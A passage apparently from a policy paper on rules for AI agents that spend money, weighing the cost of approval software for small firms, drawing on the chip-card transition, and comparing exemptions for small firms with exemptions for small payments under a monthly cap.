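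Small firms would find most of these rules harder to afford. Approval software that costs $500 a month would equal 0.02 percent of what the example firm's agent spends, but 2.5 percent for a firm whose agent spends $20,000 a month. The switch to chip cards was also hard on smaller firms. Hayashi and colleagues report that some small and medium-sized merchants that had installed chip terminals were liable for fraud while they waited for certification. Visa later stopped issuers from charging counterfeit purchases under $25 back to merchants.

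Exempting small firms would solve the cost problem, but it would also exempt many of the firms with the fewest assets to lose. Exempting small payments would be safer if a monthly cap stopped an agent or a thief from splitting a large sum into many small ones.
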